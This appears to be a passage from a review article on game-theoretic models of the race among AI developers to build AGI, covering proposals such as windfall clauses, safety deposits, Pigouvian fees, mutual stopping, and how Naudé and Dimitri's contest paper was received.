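The clause reduces the gap between winning and losing, because a losing firm may value the winner's donations. Suppose firms pledge a share w of the prize and regard the donated part as h times as bad as a disaster, with h between 0 and 1. Enmity then falls from e to **e(1 − w)/(1 − wh)**. If h is 1, the donations are worthless to the firms and enmity stays the same. In this model, taking money from the winner therefore makes the race safer only if the losers value how it is spent. Naudé and Dimitri do not say what a government should do with the revenue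 from their tax.

With two firms, µ = 2, e = 0.5 and public information, the risk of disaster is about 23%. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes with h = 0.2, the risk falls to about 13%. If they pledge all of it, enmity disappears and both firms choose complete safety. Bova and colleagues find that even pledging the whole prize raises the firms' expected payoffs if h is below about 0.4, because the gain in safety is worth more to them than the lost profit.

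Firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. At µ = 1 and e = 1, two firms would benefit from pledging the whole prize if h is below 0.83. A leading firm that already knows everyone's capabilities may also want to join. If its lead allows a safety level of only 0.3, and h is 0.4, pledging about 80% of the prize lets it choose complete safety and raises its expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.68.

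The clause would take effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm could lose by signing alone. The main weakness is enforcement, because a winner powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings might break its promise, much as it might refuse to pay Naudé and Dimitri's tax.

### Charging for risk in advance

One answer to the collection problem is to collect the money before anyone deploys the AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals who each expect the other to deploy AGI if they wait. Both would lose D in a disaster, whoever caused it. Each faces this loss whether it deploys first or second, so D doesn't affect its decision.

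Suppose deployment costs 8, the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, and D, the loss from a disaster, is 100. Each rival prefers to go first once the prize is worth 10. But with the risk of disaster included, going first loses money on average unless the prize is worth at least 35. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region" because rivals there rush to deploy systems from which they expect a loss. This assumes that the other side will deploy anyway, and just as unsafely. If waiting could prevent the disaster, D would affect each rival's choice between going first and waiting.

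Tan proposes that developers post a deposit before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. A penalty that depended on an existential disaster would be useless, because "there will be no one alive to pay out". Tan calculates that the deposit must be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin (200 in the example), to stop deployment until it benefits the two rivals jointly, and accepts that nobody could post that much. However, this calculation assumes that developers lose the deposit only if the AGI is unsafe. Under the proposal, they would lose it for any uncertified deployment, so 40 would be enough. Guaranteeing the loser about 42% of the prize would have the same effect as the full deposit, which agrees with Bova and colleagues' case for sharing.

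*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model. It proposes a voluntary organisation that helps AI laboratories share computers, data and research. Such deals bring AGI closer and leave less time for safety work, so the organisation charges a Pigouvian fee on each one, meaning a fee for the harm a deal imposes on others. It spends the fees on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

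The fee is the number of years of waiting lost, multiplied by the safety each year would have added and by the harm from a disaster, D. Suppose a deal adds 5% to the value of both laboratories' AGI projects, which grow by 20% a year. By Kapelko's formula, the laboratories then wait half a year less. If a year of waiting would make AGI four percentage points more likely to be safe, the fee is 2% of D.

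Kapelko expects large laboratories to gain far more from a deal than they pay. That is doubtful if D is the cost of a global catastrophe. In this example, the laboratories gain 5% of their projects' combined value, so they will accept the fee only if that value is more than 40% of D. Bigger deals do not help, because the fee grows in proportion to the gain. If the laboratories refuse, the scheme neither speeds up the race nor raises money for safety.

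Kapelko proves that the suicide region eventually closes if the money does come in and goes only to safety. The proof assumes that the loser keeps some share of the prize. In a strict winner-takes-all race, the region stays open until AGI is certain to be safe.

The scheme can also backfire, because some alignment research makes AI more capable as well as safer. Above a certain level of overlap between alignment and capability research, the fund cannot make AGI safe enough before a laboratory is ready to deploy it, however many deals it finances. In a stricter version of the calculation, any overlap means that financing a very large number of deals does more harm than good. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general AI capability. The fee depends on the cost of a disaster and on how quickly research improves safety, and Kapelko acknowledges that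 neither has an accepted measure.

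## Later race models and the reception of the paper, 2019 to 2026

In both earlier models, each team makes one choice and the race is then over. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled teams that choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, and worked out when regulation would leave the teams better off.

### Safe or unsafe, round by round

Two teams need W rounds of safe work to win a large prize, B, and they share a smaller income from early products along the way. An unsafe team saves the cost of precautions and works v times as fast (the paper calls this speed s). But a team that is always unsafe has a probability q of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing in that round.

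Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who copy behaviour that has worked well for others and occasionally try something different, rather than calculating a Nash equilibrium. Safe development tends to spread in this model if it has a higher payoff than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals.

The table shows a team's average payoff per round as a multiple of B/W, assuming the prize is close enough to outweigh any income along the way and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. A safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one.

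| Chance of a setback (q) | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | What spreads | Better for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Safe | Safe |

Unsafe development spreads when q is below 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78% here, but two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when q is above 1 − 1/v, or 33%. Regulation therefore helps when q is between 33% and 78%. Above that range teams are careful without regulation, and below it regulation lowers their average payoff. With more teams, this range widens because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams usually increase the danger.

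If the prize is far off, teams may take more precautions than is best for them. In the paper's example, two equally fast teams each earn 2 per round, and precautions cost 1. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe choices and q is 20%, two unsafe teams would each average 1.2 per round, while two safe teams would each earn 1. Safe development spreads anyway, because a team that gets caught leaves the whole market to its rival. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring less.

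This advice is based only on the developers' interests, since "social welfare" in the model is their average payoff. Han and colleagues also studied a version in which a setback harms every team in the race, but it still leaves out harm to people outside the race. That omission is serious for AGI, because a 30% chance of disaster would fall in the range where leaving unsafe teams alone gives higher social welfare in the model.

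### More firms and fewer resources for safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

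When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, AGI has a negative expected value for them, yet they still race. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 2, and two firms are already racing with a 50% risk of disaster. A third firm can expect −1 if it stays out. If it enters, the risk rises to 55%, but it has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no disaster. It can then expect −0.95, so it enters.

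Naudé and Dimitri's result on entry no longer holds under this change, because the result depends on a team being able to avoid any loss by staying out.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if it is above. If only a few firms remained, taxing them could therefore delay AGI but increase the risk of disaster once it arrived. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

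Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a public project that prioritises safety over speed. The government would compete with private developers, whereas in Naudé and Dimitri's procurement proposal it would be their customer. A slower rival puts less pressure on the other firms, so they can be more careful too. In the 2016 model, adding a team could not help in this way, because a new team has the same incentives as the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation and cautious public entry improve welfare only in some environments.

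### Watching a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied what two firms in that position would do without an agreement.

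Each firm improves its technology at a steady pace until it stops, after which it cannot restart. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and this risk may grow as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning profits.

Suppose the firms divide a fixed-size market in proportion to the quality of their AI, and each firm improves its AI by 4% a month. The monthly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by 0.05 percentage points every month. While the firms are level, a month of progress raises a firm's profit by about 2% if its rival stands still. By month 40 the monthly risk has also reached 2%, so a firm no longer gains by continuing, even if its rival has stopped.

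At that point, each firm is willing to stop if the other does. If one stops, the other sees it and stops at once, so the first need not worry about falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race never goes past this point if both firms are rational, know this about each other, and see immediately when a rival stops.

Observation helps here because a firm can respond to its rival's restraint by showing restraint too. In the 2016 model, where public information is never safer than ignorance, each team chooses only once and cannot respond.

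Fudenberg and Koh also prove that, even with perfect observation, development continues at least until the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress. In the example, that is about month 23, when the accumulated risk of disaster is about 12%. The risk rises to about 33% by month 40. Since the size of the market is fixed, the two firms together gain nothing in return for this risk.

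Delays in noticing that a firm has stopped make matters worse. If the delays are very long, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If they are short, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a setting where both firms would be willing to stop at the beginning. With little trust, they always race until disaster, while with a lot of trust, two rational firms very rarely do. In between, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

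This is why they call transparency "double-edged". If firms notice sooner when a rival stops, stopping first becomes less risky, but a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in transparency can make waiting so attractive that immediate stopping is no longer an equilibrium. A larger improvement restores that equilibrium. A monitoring scheme that is only somewhat better than none could therefore do harm.

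The assumption that firms cannot restart is important because a laboratory that pauses can usually resume work with the same staff and computers. Rivals that saw it pause would therefore have less reason to trust that it had stopped for good.

### How much faster competing laboratories go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculated how much competition speeds up development in one scenario. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. If all three laboratories use half their computing power this way, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the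 risk to about 4%.

Going slower helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the calibration, a year of this research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But slowing down is difficult because computing power doubles every six months. Halving the share spent on capability research delays the finish only from month 18 to month 22. By Gan's formula, delaying it to month 69 would require a share below 0.1%, and with a share of 1% the finish would come at about month 46. The common rule would therefore nearly halt capability research, and inspectors would have to detect very small violations.

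Gan attributes much of the laboratories' extra speed to the contest for the prize. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory counts only a third of the risk would justify giving up just 0.75 points of safety to save a month, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. Removing the contest first, before making the laboratories count the full risk, eliminates over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 44%.

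These percentages rest on assumptions, not on measurements of real laboratories. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two forces do not. If the race takes less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces that choice.

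The calculation gives some support to Naudé and Dimitri's focus on the prize. If the contest is the main reason for haste, reducing what the winner gains over the others should slow the race. Safety requirements alone do less, since even requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

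Restraint by a single laboratory also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. This is a reason for caution about the public project that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider. But if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. This is consistent with the 2016 finding that ignorance is safest, because that finding concerns information about who leads, while here the laboratories also share the technology itself. Real open-source releases come late, leave out some of the research, and help foreign rivals.

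### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game much like the one in the 2019 model. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

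Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk. The main analysis covered the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those in the 60% group, and willingness to take risks in a separate task did not predict unsafe choices. The researchers looked only afterwards at how players responded to the state of the race.

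The clearest result of that exploratory analysis is that players copied their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were 80% to 90% higher. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for players' first choices, the estimated effect was about a fifth and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). But for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice.

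Every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. Each setback also hurt only the participant who suffered it, whereas in the 2016 model one team's disaster harms everyone. Still, the copying fits the idea behind Fudenberg and Koh's model that visible restraint can encourage restraint, and it also fits the idea that one careless developer makes others careless.

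### Who took up Naudé and Dimitri's paper

The only work that IDEAS, a database of economics research, lists as citing Naudé and Dimitri's 2018 working paper is a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum. The review covers collective action on AI, meaning situations in which the outcome depends on many people's choices. In his summary, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) writes that the review considers government regulation, private markets and self-organised communities as possible solutions, and that no single approach is enough. Nearly all of Naudé and Dimitri's proposals fall under government regulation. Neither de Neufville's summary nor the one by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where he worked, mentions their paper.

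The citation count of one is certainly too low. It comes from automatically extracted references and covers the working paper, not the journal article. It misses Bova and colleagues' 2021 paper on the windfall clause, which discusses Naudé and Dimitri's model, and Currie's draft thesis from February 2026, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*. The thesis also shows how differently later writers have used the two race papers. It gives Naudé and Dimitri one sentence, noting that they consider how race dynamics can shape the outcomes of AI development, and takes the rules of its race largely from the 2013 report, "Racing to the Precipice".

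Currie adds economic growth to those rules. As AI makes everyone richer, winning matters less compared with staying alive, so teams eventually stop racing, though they may stop far too late. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the chance of survival is about 25%, compared with 67% under the best policy for society. Currie bases the low enmity on the Second World War, after which the losers recovered well. By 1980, Japan's income per person was about 77% of the American level.

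Economists working on AI races in 2026 have also left out the contest model. Fudenberg and Koh discuss the 2016 paper in their literature review, as does Gan in his or her own, but neither review mentions Naudé and Dimitri. The omission is more surprising in Fudenberg and Koh's case, because they devote a paragraph to contests, cite Tullock's 1980 work and use a contest function in their main example. The 43 references in Han and colleagues' paper include Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman but not Naudé and Dimitri. The same is true of the formal models that Fernández Domingos and Han survey in their introduction.

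One likely reason is that most of these authors wanted to explain why developers give up safety for speed, a choice the teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model never face. Anyone who needed a contest function could take it directly from Tullock.

The 2016 paper is widely used, but this does not mean that later research has confirmed it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes the view that racing serves a country's interests, cites it among works arguing that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage, though that trade-off is an assumption of the model. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on AI races lists only the 2016 paper as further reading.

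Naudé and Dimitri kept working on the subject. *The race against the robots and the fallacy of the giant cheesecake* (Naudé, 2019) discussed AI arms races but concluded that neither massive job losses nor a "Singularity", a point at which AI progress escapes human control, was imminent. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024), a chapter in their book on the economics of AI, again modelled the race as a contest that a government could steer towards a better AGI. It emphasises the same insights as Naudé and Dimitri's earlier paper, that the teams' goals matter and so does the possibility of a second prize.
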